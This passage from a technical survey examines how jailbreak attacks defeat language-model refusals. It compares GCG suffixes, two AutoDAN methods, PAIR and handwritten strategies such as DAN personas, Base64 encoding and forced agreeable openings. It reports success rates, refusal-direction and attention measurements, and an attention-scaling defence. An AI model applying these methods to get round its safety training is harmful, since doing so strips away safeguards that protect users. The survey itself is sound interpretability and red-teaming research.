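The dominance scores of all parts of the prompt add up to one. For example, suppose Y has two entries, (3, 4), and the suffix contributes (3, 3) while the instruction contributes (0, 1). The suffix's dominance is then (9 + 12) / 25 = 0.84, and the instruction's is 4 / 25 = 0.16.

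Ben-Tov and colleagues compared 100 GCG suffixes with random text, irrelevant facts, formatting requests, and commands to begin the reply in a certain way, including a handwritten jailbreak. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any of the others, and the harmful instruction's contribution shrank accordingly. They call this "hijacking".

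Suffixes with higher dominance also worked on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 at layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. To check whether dominance was just a by-product of success, the researchers repeated the analysis using only prompts that the model had refused, and the relationship remained. A correlation of 0.55 still leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained, and there was no correlation at the first and last layers.

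A defence based on the same finding provides further causal evidence. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their size. The success rate of a set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen 2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most about two percentage points.

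### Reading a suffix and measuring its effect

The text of a GCG suffix reveals almost nothing about refusal, but measuring the activations it causes has shown which attention heads contribute to the refusal direction and at which tokens it is largely determined whether the model refuses. It has also shown that a model can fail to refuse when something else in the prompt has more influence than the request at those tokens.

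The measurements depended on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had already derived from ordinary, readable instructions. Without it, they would have seen thousands of activations change and had no way to tell which mattered. They also needed the random suffixes to rule out a general reaction to gibberish.

Researchers who use feature visualization hope to learn what a unit responds to by examining the optimized input. In the suffix studies, researchers already knew which behaviour they were investigating and used the optimized text to disturb it. The text didn't have to be readable to do that, so these results offer little help to someone trying to interpret an unknown SAE feature from a page of fragments that activate it.

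Measuring the refusal direction alone can also mislead. On that measure, a harmful request with a suffix looks like a harmless request, but the dominance scores show that the suffix dominates the template tokens more than ordinary prompts do, even harmless ones. The model has therefore not simply mistaken the harmful request for a harmless one, because the suffix brings the refusal direction to a normal value in an abnormal way. Geirhos and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in image models.

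### Several internal routes to one output

Quite different internal changes could produce the output that GCG targets. A model might open with "Sure" because it is following an instruction to do so, because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it does represent the request as harmful and still does not refuse. Any of these would satisfy the search objective. One can therefore object that a suffix need not express any concept, and that studying it may reveal only the internal change the search happened to find.

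There is good evidence for separate routes to suppressing refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found different SAE features for harm and for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Turning down the harm features also suppressed the refusal features, at rates of 0.48 and 0.51 in the two models, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features. A jailbreak could therefore act on either set of features. *HARC* (2026) finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers, and suggests that certain jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

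Refusal may involve more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several that control it independently, meaning that removing one barely changes how strongly the others appear in the activations. To test whether a prompt could influence one of these directions, they added a term to GCG's objective that rewarded suppressing it. The resulting suffixes did suppress it, and they succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction outright. This shows that text can suppress a second refusal direction, but not that GCG would do so without the added term.

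Ball and colleagues found that the push away from one direction predicted success in every model they studied, which suggests that ordinary GCG suffixes have a good deal in common. But they measured that direction after the model had read the whole prompt, and by then different mechanisms could have produced the same effect. For example, a suffix that hides the harm and a suffix that draws attention away from the request could both produce a large push. The attention experiments are better evidence for a particular mechanism because they intervene on a specific connection. However, most of them concern a single model, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions the suffix's contribution amplifies.

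Suffixes that contain recognizable words don't necessarily work by getting the model to obey them, although a reader would most naturally infer that they do. *FlipJev* (2026) tests this for suffixes from a different search method, which change the decisions that a model called Jev makes about documents. The original suffixes flipped 46% of the decisions. When the researchers replaced one word in each suffix, the name of a label, the rate fell to 3%, so a readable word was essential. They then added an instruction that should have weakened the suffixes if Jev were treating them as commands, but the flip rate rose to 59%.

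The objection is therefore correct about what the text expresses. If a suffix works by outweighing the request at a few tokens, the search selects for strong attention contributions, and a string can have those without meaning anything related to refusal. This may be part of why the suffixes are unreadable, along with the sheer number of unreadable strings. The internal measurements can still identify the route by which a suffix works, provided that researchers test that route by intervention and on many suffixes.

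Choosing an internal target, such as a neuron or an SAE feature, reduces the problem because fewer steps separate the text from the quantity being optimized. Some of the problem remains, because overlap with unrelated directions can also raise a feature's activation.

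## AutoDAN: readable attacks generated by gradients

GCG's search does not reward readable text. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds such a reward and applies it to every token. The paper reports that the resulting attacks are readable and use strategies also found in handwritten jailbreaks. If so, a reader could learn from the text, without measuring activations, how a model's safety training fails.

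### Two methods with the same name

Two groups each published a method called AutoDAN in October 2023. The name refers to "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a family of handwritten jailbreaks that circulated online. Zhu and colleagues' method starts with an empty suffix and uses gradients to add one token at a time.

Liu, Xu and colleagues' *AutoDAN* (2023) instead starts from a handwritten DAN prompt. A language model rewrites the prompt into many variants. A genetic algorithm then recombines their sentences and words, keeping the versions that score best on the same kind of target GCG uses. The evolved prompts succeeded on 98% of requests with Vicuna-7B and 61% with Llama 2, compared with 34% and 2% for the handwritten prompt alone.

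The readable strategies in these evolved prompts are little evidence that such strategies emerge on their own, because the starting prompt already contained one. In a basic version of the method, success on Llama 2 fell from 42% to 27% when Liu and colleagues removed the DAN prompt, but they replaced it with another readable instruction of similar length. Only the method of Zhu and colleagues can test whether readable strategies emerge without being supplied.

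The two methods are still easy to confuse. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues but describes a genetic search, while *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses "AutoDAN" for the method of Liu and colleagues. A similarly named agent, AutoDAN-Turbo, collects jailbreak strategies automatically (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). From here on, "AutoDAN" alone means the method of Zhu and colleagues.

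### How AutoDAN chooses a token

AutoDAN has the same target as GCG, a reply y* that opens by agreeing to the request. It writes the suffix from left to right and never changes a token once it has settled on it. For the next position, it first scores every token v in the vocabulary:

shortlist score(v) = w₁ · (−g_v) + ln p(v | text so far)

Here g_v is the gradient entry for v, as in GCG, so −g_v estimates how much v would help the target. The second term is the log-probability that the attacked model itself assigns to v as the next token. The 512 tokens with the highest scores form the shortlist. AutoDAN then runs the model on each of them to replace the estimate with an exact value:

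final score(v) = w₂ · ln p(y* | text so far, v) + ln p(v | text so far)

AutoDAN draws a token at random, strongly favouring high scores. It then repeats both steps from the new token until the same candidate scores highest twice, which takes about four rounds.

The log-probabilities of a suffix of n tokens sum to −n · H(t), so AutoDAN's readability term is the fluency penalty from the first section in another form. AutoDAN applies it both when shortlisting tokens and when making the final choice. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with a version of GCG that applies a fluency penalty only in the final choice, when the shortlist may no longer contain any readable tokens. When they removed the readability term from AutoDAN's shortlisting step, the perplexity of its suffixes rose above 100.

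The sum of the two terms also adapts to the sentence. Suppose again that the request is "Name a colour" and the target reply is "Teal", and set w₂ to 1. In this invented example, "lagoon" raises the log-probability of "Teal" by 2.30 at either of two positions:

| Suffix so far | Next token | ln p(token) | ln p("Teal") | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| that reminds you of the | sky | −2.12 | −3.91 | −6.03 |
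| that reminds you of the | lagoon | −3.22 | −1.61 | −4.83 |
| from the tiles of a swim | ming | −0.02 | −3.91 | −3.93 |
| from the tiles of a swim | lagoon | −11.51 | −1.61 | −13.12 |

Many nouns can follow "the", so choosing "lagoon" lowers the fluency score by only 1.10, and it is selected. After "swim", the model assigns a 98% probability to "ming". Choosing "lagoon" there would lower the fluency score by 11.49, far more than the target term would add. The target therefore determines the token only where grammar leaves a choice. In an illustration by Zhu and colleagues, adding the target term replaced four of the five leading candidates at an open position but only one of five at a constrained one.

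AutoDAN used a w₂ of 100, which gives the target much more influence than in this example. The text can stay grammatical at that weight only if a single token usually changes the target's log-probability very little. In its experiments, values from 50 to 100 worked well, and very large ones made the text unreadable.

### Perplexity and success in 2023

Zhu and colleagues optimized suffixes on either one request or 25, then tested them on 25 new requests. The table shows averages over five runs.

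| Model | Method | Suffix perplexity | Success, trained on 1 request | Success, trained on 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 287,884 | 44.0% | 96.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG with penalty | 1,143 | 34.4% | 86.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 12 | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG | 615,979 | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG with penalty | 287 | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| Guanaco-7B | AutoDAN | 42 | 69.3% | 89.3% |
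| Pythia-12B | GCG | 8,603 | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Pythia-12B | GCG with penalty | 484 | 58.0% | 94.0% |
| Pythia-12B | AutoDAN | 63 | 82.0% | 95.5% |

The perplexities come from Vicuna-13B, a larger relative of the attacked Vicuna model. GCG's suffixes for Vicuna have perplexities far above 32,000, the value for a uniform random guess over the vocabulary, so they contain tokens to which Vicuna-13B assigns a probability below 1 in 32,000.

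AutoDAN's perplexity of 12 is well below the median of 126 for real user prompts, but this doesn't mean its suffixes are more natural than what people write. One Vicuna model helped to write the text and another scored it, so the low perplexity partly means that the text is typical of Vicuna. A perplexity of 12 is about 2.5 nats, which is also below Graham and colleagues' cut-off for repetitive text, although they used a different measuring model. An average can also hide unusual stretches. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) shows a fluent suffix from another attack method that a perplexity measure misses but that stands out in token-by-token entropy.

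These figures are also hard to compare across papers. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2, an older model, to measure the perplexity of prompts from GCG attacks on Vicuna-7B, and got an average of 1,532.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the results with one training request that readable attacks generalize better to new requests. The evidence is strong on Vicuna, where AutoDAN beat GCG by 34 points. On Guanaco, the penalized GCG did slightly better than AutoDAN, but a gap of 1.1 points over five runs is weak evidence of a difference. On Pythia, plain GCG did better than AutoDAN by 6.7 points. However, Pythia has no safety training and complied with 84% of the test requests without any suffix, so an attack could add little. Without a suffix, Guanaco complied with 28% of the requests and Vicuna with 4%.

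With 25 training requests, GCG led on all three models. This is probably because an unconstrained search on a single request exploits that request's peculiarities, which either a language prior or more training requests can prevent. If so, fluency helps most when there is little training data, and it helps whether or not the readable text expresses a concept.

Llama 2 was the hardest model for AutoDAN to attack, and AutoDAN's suffixes for it were the least readable. When suffixes trained on one request were tried on new ones, with GPT-4 judging the replies, AutoDAN succeeded 35.0% of the time (standard deviation 16 points) and GCG 11.7% (10 points). To reach 35.0%, Zhu and colleagues had to raise w₂ from its usual 100 to 150, and perplexity rose to 769. With w₂ at 100, AutoDAN succeeded 11.3% of the time.

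They also tried suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B against the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available in mid-2023. AutoDAN's suffixes succeeded 66.1% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 16.7% for GCG and 12.2% for GCG with a penalty. On GPT-4, the rates were 29.4%, 0% and 5.0%. The comparison covers only suffixes optimized on a single model, while Zou and colleagues had optimized GCG's suffixes on several models together to make them transfer.

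The rates are probably also too high, because any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. Zhu and colleagues hand-labelled a separate sample of 200 replies from each model to AutoDAN prompts. They judged 56.8% of the GPT-3.5 replies to be real successes, while phrase matching counted 73.0%. For GPT-4, the figures were 10.5% and 23.5%.

### The effect of length

AutoDAN keeps adding tokens to its suffix and can exceed 200, while GCG's suffixes stayed at 20 tokens. Zhu and colleagues kept the version from each run that did best on the training requests. AutoDAN's suffixes usually worked best within 50 tokens, so the ones kept could be more than twice as long as GCG's. AutoDAN's advantage on Vicuna might therefore come from length rather than readability.

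Later studies suggest that extra length would not have helped GCG on new requests. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested an unreadable suffix meant to work on many inputs. Lengthening it from 20 tokens to 25 and then 30 reduced success on new inputs to 64.1% and then 45.5%. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model used in the search, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to other models. Both papers attribute these results to overfitting.

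Fluent suffixes seem to need more tokens. *LARGO* (2025) generated fluent suffixes against Llama 2 7B, and success rose from 13% at 50 tokens to 65% at 300. Readable text needs many of its tokens for grammar, so it makes sense that each one contributes less to the target. An AutoDAN suffix cut to 20 tokens might lose much of its lead over GCG, and a 50-token GCG suffix probably wouldn't catch up. Zhu and colleagues didn't run either comparison between the methods, so their results can't separate the two factors.

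### Comparisons since 2023

Later comparisons are only indirect evidence about AutoDAN, because they mostly test the genetic AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues or other fluent attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on ten open models under a single fluency limit, based on how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. Under this limit, GCG succeeded 24% of the time on average, only four percentage points less than without it. The genetic AutoDAN succeeded 19% of the time, and two other attacks designed for fluency succeeded 13% and 10% of the time.

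GCG was thus stronger on average than attacks built to be readable, but not on every model. On Gemma 2 2B, the genetic AutoDAN succeeded 50% of the time and GCG 30%. Boreiko and colleagues also set a lenient limit, which admits 99.9% of ordinary text, and text that meets it can still be unreadable. Their result is therefore more about the strength of the attacks than the value of readable text.

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four newer models, including Gemma 4, under the same compute limit. Beam searches, which build text from left to right as AutoDAN does, performed worse than GCG and its variants, although some beam searches stopped after using less than a tenth of the allowed compute.

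A second experiment, on Gemma 3 12B, started the search from a handwritten jailbreak, which more than doubled median success on new requests. Surrounding the request with a handwritten template worked even better, but most of that effect came from the template rather than the optimized text. Searches that start from scratch evidently fail to find much of what makes handwritten attacks work.

### Where the strategies come from

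Zhu and colleagues sorted examples of AutoDAN's suffixes using categories that other researchers had devised for handwritten jailbreaks. Some suffixes move the request into fiction, another language or program code. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these work because safety training did not cover such settings. Others add detailed instructions about format or style, so that following instructions competes with refusing.

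Some evidence suggests that these strategies reflect weaknesses in the model. When Zhu and colleagues left the target out of either the shortlist or the final choice, almost no attacks succeeded, so an ordinary fluent continuation isn't enough. The suffixes also worked on requests and models that the search had not used, which would be surprising if they relied only on quirks of Vicuna.

However, the fluency term alone would favour similar text. It rewards suffixes that are likely to follow an instruction, and grammar limits the options. "Name a colour" might continue with "in French", "from a fantasy novel" or "using only one word". The first two shift the domain and the third adds a detailed instruction, though no one optimized them to attack anything. The ChatGPT conversations in Vicuna's training data may also include handwritten jailbreaks, so the model may have seen examples even though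 the search started "from scratch", without any.

One of the published suffixes looks very much like a product of the language prior. It begins with a fictional setting, then moves to an invented moderator's warning and a polite reply that asks for something harmless. That is a plausible continuation of a chat transcript, but it's hard to see how it would help the attack.

Counting how often the same strategies appear in fluent continuations written without a target could settle much of this. If they appear just as often, the language model produces them by default, and they can't be sufficient for success, since such continuations almost never succeed. If they are much rarer, optimizing for the target must have selected for them. Zhu and colleagues give examples but no such count. Another test would be to delete the fictional setting from a suffix and measure its success again, much as *FlipJev*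 replaced label names.

In a different experiment, the readable text did reveal what it had been optimized to do. Zhu and colleagues optimized prompts to make a model disclose its developer's instructions, and the results included plain requests to repeat earlier text. AutoDAN's prompts succeeded on 95.6% of new cases with Vicuna-7B, while a handwritten request with much the same meaning succeeded on only 2%. Reading the optimized prompts doesn't explain why their wording works so much better.

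In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of fluency from that of length in a harmless task. They used AutoDAN's search to find a text of up to 16 tokens that matches a given picture, with and without a fluency term from GPT-2. The search produced readable text only with the term. For pictures generated from 100 prompts, the readable texts were also closer in meaning to the original prompts. This may be partly because the search optimized better with the term, since those texts also matched the pictures more closely.

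One picture showed a friendly goblin covered in branches and moss. The fluent text described a smiling green elf from "Magic Treefolk", a franchise that Williams and colleagues believe does not exist. The text produced without the fluency term was a jumble, but it included "goblin", "troll", "grass" and "branch". The jumble gives a more accurate idea of the picture, and someone who had only the two texts could not tell that the fluency term had probably supplied the franchise.

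## Human-written attacks compared with machine-made ones

AutoDAN's suffixes contain recognizable strategies, but these may come from the language prior. Someone who writes an attack by hand can explain what its strategy was meant to do. Researchers can check that explanation, which may be wrong, by changing the wording and measuring the model's activations. They have also made some of the same measurements on GCG suffixes, so they can compare how readable and unreadable attacks affect a model internally.

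### How people search

Red-teamers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, and they aim for an outcome they can see. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) sorts outcomes into refusals, answers to the harmful request, and unclear replies. The attacker in the paper uses a chat window, has no access to the model's weights or training data, and can revise a prompt after reading the reply.

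Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, treat human attacks as a version of the loop that automated attacks run, in which the result of one attempt shapes the next. But the two searches get very different information. A full GCG run computes 256,000 exact losses, which are precise enough to distinguish a probability of 0.02 from one of 0.03. A person gets one reply at a time, and a refusal gives little idea of how close the attempt came.

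People make up for this by taking larger steps. In the earlier example, the request was "Name a colour" and the target reply was "Teal". A person might add "between blue and green". If the model answers "Turquoise", the next version might ask for the colour that shares its name with a duck. Each attempt is based on a belief about what the model knows, and it replaces a whole phrase, so the search doesn't have to pass through half-changed text.

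In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in every scenario, while the paper calls current gradient attacks unreliable.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails:

- Competing objectives: training rewards a chat model for continuing text plausibly, for following instructions and for being safe. A prompt can set the first two goals against the third.
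- Mismatched generalization: a model's general training covers many more kinds of text than its safety training. It may therefore understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse.

One attack based on competing objectives tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalizes models for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. GCG targets the same kind of opening.

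Wei and colleagues tested this explanation on 32 harmful requests in 2023. GPT-4 complied with 22% of them when the prompt included the agreeable phrase, and with 6% when they changed the phrase to "Hello!". The difference is only five requests, which is weak evidence by itself. A second attack gave rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and it succeeded 25% of the time. It never succeeded when they inverted the rules to encourage apologies.

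Their main example of mismatched generalization is Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand encoded requests. GPT-4 could read them, and it complied with 34% of requests when the attack encoded the request and asked for an encoded answer, compared with 3% of plain requests. This fits the hypothesis, which predicts that some weaknesses appear only once a model is capable enough. But GPT-4 complied with only 9% when the attack encoded just the request, and 6% when it just asked for an encoded answer. If GPT-4 had simply failed to recognize encoded requests as harmful, encoding the request alone should have produced most of the effect.

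These checks were possible because the attacks consist of sentences. When a strategy is written in words, researchers can predict which changes to the prompt will matter, and they can test an instruction by replacing it with its opposite. A GCG suffix such as "lamp }} seven" has no known opposite, and researchers can't make such predictions about it until they measure its effects.

An attack's success doesn't prove that its author is right about why it works. *LARGO* decoded random internal vectors into fluent paragraphs that read much like its optimized attack suffixes, but the optimized suffixes succeeded far more often. The features a reader notices in an attack may therefore also appear in texts that don't work.

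Wei and colleagues could test their two explanations only through the models' replies. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the causes of jailbreaks are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on one of the two, mismatched generalization, to argue that attacks that fail separately may succeed when combined.

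### GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on one map

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, compared three automated attacks, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, inside the same models. AutoDAN, a genetic attack by Liu and colleagues, starts from a handwritten prompt. In PAIR, one language model repeatedly rewrites a request for another. PAIR is the closest of the three to human red-teaming because it needs no access to the target's internals.

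They ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of similar form and length through each model and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of the text. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and kept the first two. Every prompt thus became a point on a flat map. If c_a is the centre of the harmless points and c_r the centre of the harmful ones, the "acceptance direction" is

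e = (c_a − c_r) / |c_a − c_r|

The table shows how far prompts still were, on average, from the harmless centre along this direction. In each attack column, the first number is for failed prompts and the second for successful ones, with the number of successes out of 100 in brackets.

| Model | Original request | GCG | Genetic AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.0 | 72.6 / 45.5 (40) | 74.9 / 46.1 (11) | 37.5 / 28.9 (6) |
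| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 49.3 / 27.9 (18) | 38.9 / 29.2 (5) | 26.7 / 24.5 (6) |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 | 41.7 / 39.4 (60) | 44.7 / 35.1 (1) | 29.3 / 27.2 (12) |
| Gemma 7B | 71.5 | 40.7 / 38.3 (60) | 61.0 / 43.5 (54) | 33.9 / 35.9 (36) |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.5 | 39.0 / 31.7 (99) | none / 18.3 (100) | 15.7 / 17.2 (54) |

On the three Llama models, successful prompts were on average closer to the harmless centre than failed ones for every attack. Readability made little difference to this measure. On Llama 2 7B, successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts were both about halfway between the two centres, although 99 of 100 GCG prompts exceeded a perplexity of 120 and none of the AutoDAN prompts did. Some averages come from very few prompts, and AutoDAN's average for Llama 3 comes from one.

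The pattern fails on Gemma 7B, where PAIR's successful prompts were farther from the harmless centre than its failed ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of explicit safety training, and report that only 8% of the variation in Gemma's activations lies between the harmful and harmless groups. But Arditi and colleagues searched over layers and tokens and found a direction that controls refusal in Gemma 7B, so the model may well separate harmful from harmless prompts somewhere other than the last layer.

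The distances for Vicuna, which Lin and colleagues report only in an appendix, are a more serious problem. Successful prompts from all three attacks were, on average, farther from the harmless centre than the original requests. These averages cover 253 successful prompts, while the Llama results cover 159.

Position on the map also does not predict success across methods. On every Llama model, PAIR's failures were closer to the harmless centre than GCG's successes, possibly because PAIR rewrites the request. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) distinguishes attacks that wrap the original request in other text, such as GCG and AutoDAN, from attacks that reword it. A reworded request can look more harmless because it asks for something milder, and Lin and colleagues counted off-topic answers as failures.

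To test whether movement along the acceptance direction helps an attack, they also gave GCG a new objective that rewards it. GCG's success rate on 520 requests rose from 41% to 69% on Llama 2 7B and from 62% to 81% on Gemma. So the movement helps, even on the model where the two groups overlap, but it isn't enough on its own. On Llama 2 7B, the failed prompts from the new search were on average 32.6 from the harmless centre, closer than the successful prompts from ordinary GCG, which averaged 45.5.

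### The harmfulness direction

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied many more handwritten strategies. They collected 26 types of jailbreak, mostly from Wei and colleagues, and added GCG suffixes. They tried these on 352 harmful requests and concentrated on four models that were relatively easy to attack: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

They computed a harmfulness direction with the same subtraction that gives the refusal direction, but at the last token of the user's instruction instead of the template tokens after it. The harmless requests were rewrites of the harmful ones that kept most of the words. They used cosine similarity to measure how strongly a prompt expressed the direction. This is the projection after rescaling both vectors to length 1, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

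Successful jailbreaks generally lowered this similarity at the end of the instruction. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. The size of the drop did not follow the success rate. "Distractors" and "poems" tended to lower the similarity most, but they succeeded 79% and 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, while a role-play prompt called AIM succeeded 97% of the time.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery single out "evil confidant", another role-play prompt, as the exception. It succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen, with a less pronounced drop in harmfulness. They suggest that a model may still detect the harm in such cases but comply because of its training to follow instructions, which would be an instance of competing objectives.

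Similarity can also be lower simply because the prompt includes other subjects. The "distractors" type places the harmful request among several unrelated ones, so the last token may reflect those too. Arditi and colleagues checked for this kind of effect in GCG by using random suffixes. For handwritten attacks, the equivalent control would be framing text of the same length that doesn't make the model comply.

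The same study has stronger evidence that the attacks have something in common. For each type, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery computed a "jailbreak vector", the average change in a middle layer's activations when they added the jailbreak to a request. The vectors of different types had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. They then reran successful attacks while subtracting one type's vector from the model's activations. The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. The GCG vector, which was derived from unreadable suffixes, reduced the rate to 0% on all three models where they tried it, so it stopped readable attacks too.

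To test how much of this effect depends on harmfulness, they removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the experiment. The remaining success rate rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B and from 0.1% to 30% on Qwen, but barely changed on MPT, from 5% to 7%. Harmfulness therefore accounts for much of the shared effect in Vicuna and Qwen but almost none in MPT.

### Does similar movement mean one mechanism?

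Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery conclude that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism, with reduced harmfulness as a central part of it. Similar changes in activations give that conclusion only limited support. Suppose one attack changes a list of activations by (−5, 4, 0) and another by (−5, 0, 4), where the first entry measures harmfulness. Both attacks lower harmfulness equally, and the overall cosine similarity of their changes is 25/41, or 0.61, which is within the range the study reports, but their other changes are unrelated. A two-dimensional map can also hide such differences. On Llama 2 7B, the two dimensions that Lin and colleagues kept contain about half of the variation among their reference prompts.

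The jailbreak vectors don't fit this example exactly, because removing the harmfulness direction reduced their similarity only slightly. They share something else, but it need not be a mechanism for defeating refusal. A jailbreak prompt is usually longer than the bare request and contains extra instructions, so all the vectors may partly represent those properties. One of the study's control vectors, made by translating requests into Italian, resembled the jailbreak vectors much less, but translation doesn't add instructions, so this control can't rule out this explanation.

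The subtraction test has a similar limitation. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even harmless requests by adding the refusal direction. If a jailbreak vector points away from refusal, subtracting it pushes the model toward refusal, which could stop an attack regardless of how the attack worked.

By definition, every successful attack also ends with the model complying. Lin and colleagues measured close to that point, in the last layer and just before the reply, where prompts could look alike even if their earlier effects were quite different.

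*HARC* found such differences by measuring harmfulness and refusal separately in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 27, ordinary harmful requests activated both directions, and three kinds of successful attack departed from this in different ways:

| Attack | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten DAN persona | active | suppressed |
| PAIR | suppressed | active |
| CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code | suppressed | suppressed |

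At layer 12, the two directions were so entangled that the same measurement could hardly have separated these attacks. The DAN result fits competing objectives, because the model represents the harm and still doesn't refuse. CodeAttack fits mismatched generalization. PAIR is harder to explain, since an active refusal direction should produce a refusal. Layer 27 may come too late to affect the decision, or the direction may not measure exactly refusal. *HARC* did not include GCG, so it doesn't show where unreadable suffixes would fall.

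Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that one explanation covers all jailbreaks and look for a separate one in each case. Their method compares a successful jailbreak with the original request the model refused. It estimates which SAE feature, at which token, would do most to restore the refusal if set back to its value in the original request. It makes that change, recomputes the estimates and repeats until the model refuses. On a Llama chat model this took six changes on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

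The most important changes were at the tokens of the user's request in earlier layers, and almost all at punctuation and template tokens in later layers. That would make sense if attacks start in different ways and converge on a few tokens that determine the model's reply. The results of *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) also challenge the assumption that the relevant features are the same across attack types or that simple linear methods can isolate them, even though its methods could predict from a prompt's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed.

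Attacks that converge may still have different effects. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured attention and found that GCG suffixes dominated the last template token more than a handwritten jailbreak did, so GCG probably relies more on outweighing the request at that token.

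## What unreadable machine-made prompts contain

When a GCG suffix gets a model to comply with a harmful request, its effect depends on both the request and the model's training to refuse, so it is hard to tell whether the suffix means anything to the model by itself. Several groups have therefore studied unreadable prompts on harmless text. They search for gibberish that has the same effect as an ordinary prompt, which gives them a readable text for comparison, and then analyze the gibberish token by token.

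### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with an ordinary prompt p*, such as "Describe the star formation process", and had a model write 100 replies to it. They then searched for the prompt under which those replies are most likely:

p = argmax Σ ln P(dᵢ | p)

where d₁ to d₁₀₀ are the replies. This is a maximum-likelihood problem in which the replies are the data and the prompt is the unknown. The search used GCG and started either from arbitrary tokens (a "cold start") or from a prompt that GPT-4 suggested after reading the replies (a "warm start"). They call the results "evil twins", because the prompts behave like the originals but are unintelligible.

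To measure how closely two prompts match, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p* ‖ p) = average of [ ln P(d | p*) − ln P(d | p) ]

with the average taken over replies d to the original prompt. It is zero only if both prompts give every reply the same probability. For example, suppose the original prompt makes a model answer "red" or "blue" with a probability of 0.5 each, and a second prompt makes these probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75), or 0.14 nats. Over a full reply the differences at each token add up, so the numbers are larger.

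For the star prompt, GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a divergence of 16.3. The evil twin, a jumble that ends in "cation of stars efect", has a divergence of 4.4. The original prompt thus makes a typical reply about 80 times as probable as the twin does, and about 12 million times as probable as GPT-4's question does. Most people would still say GPT-4's question is closer in meaning. The divergence also depends on the exact wording of the replies, and a model may begin its answer to a question differently from its response to an instruction.

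Twins matched the original more often when the optimization started from readable text. Across 100 prompts, warm-start twins matched the original better than GPT-4's guess did 92% of the time, compared with 54% for cold-start twins.

Even cold-start twins contain recognizable language. The one for "When were atomic weapons first used?" includes the Spanish word for "when", the word "nuclear" and most of a Russian word for "used".

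Many twins also work on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 warm-start twins from Vicuna-7B to a range of models and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply answered the original prompt. GPT-4 gave its highest rating to 71 replies from Vicuna-7B itself, 75 from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku, the lowest count. Warm-start twins may transfer partly because they often keep whole phrases from GPT-4's suggestion, which any capable model can read. Cold-start twins transferred less evenly across the Pythia family. Twins from the smallest model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter one, while twins from the larger model did about equally well on both.

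### Adding a fluency term

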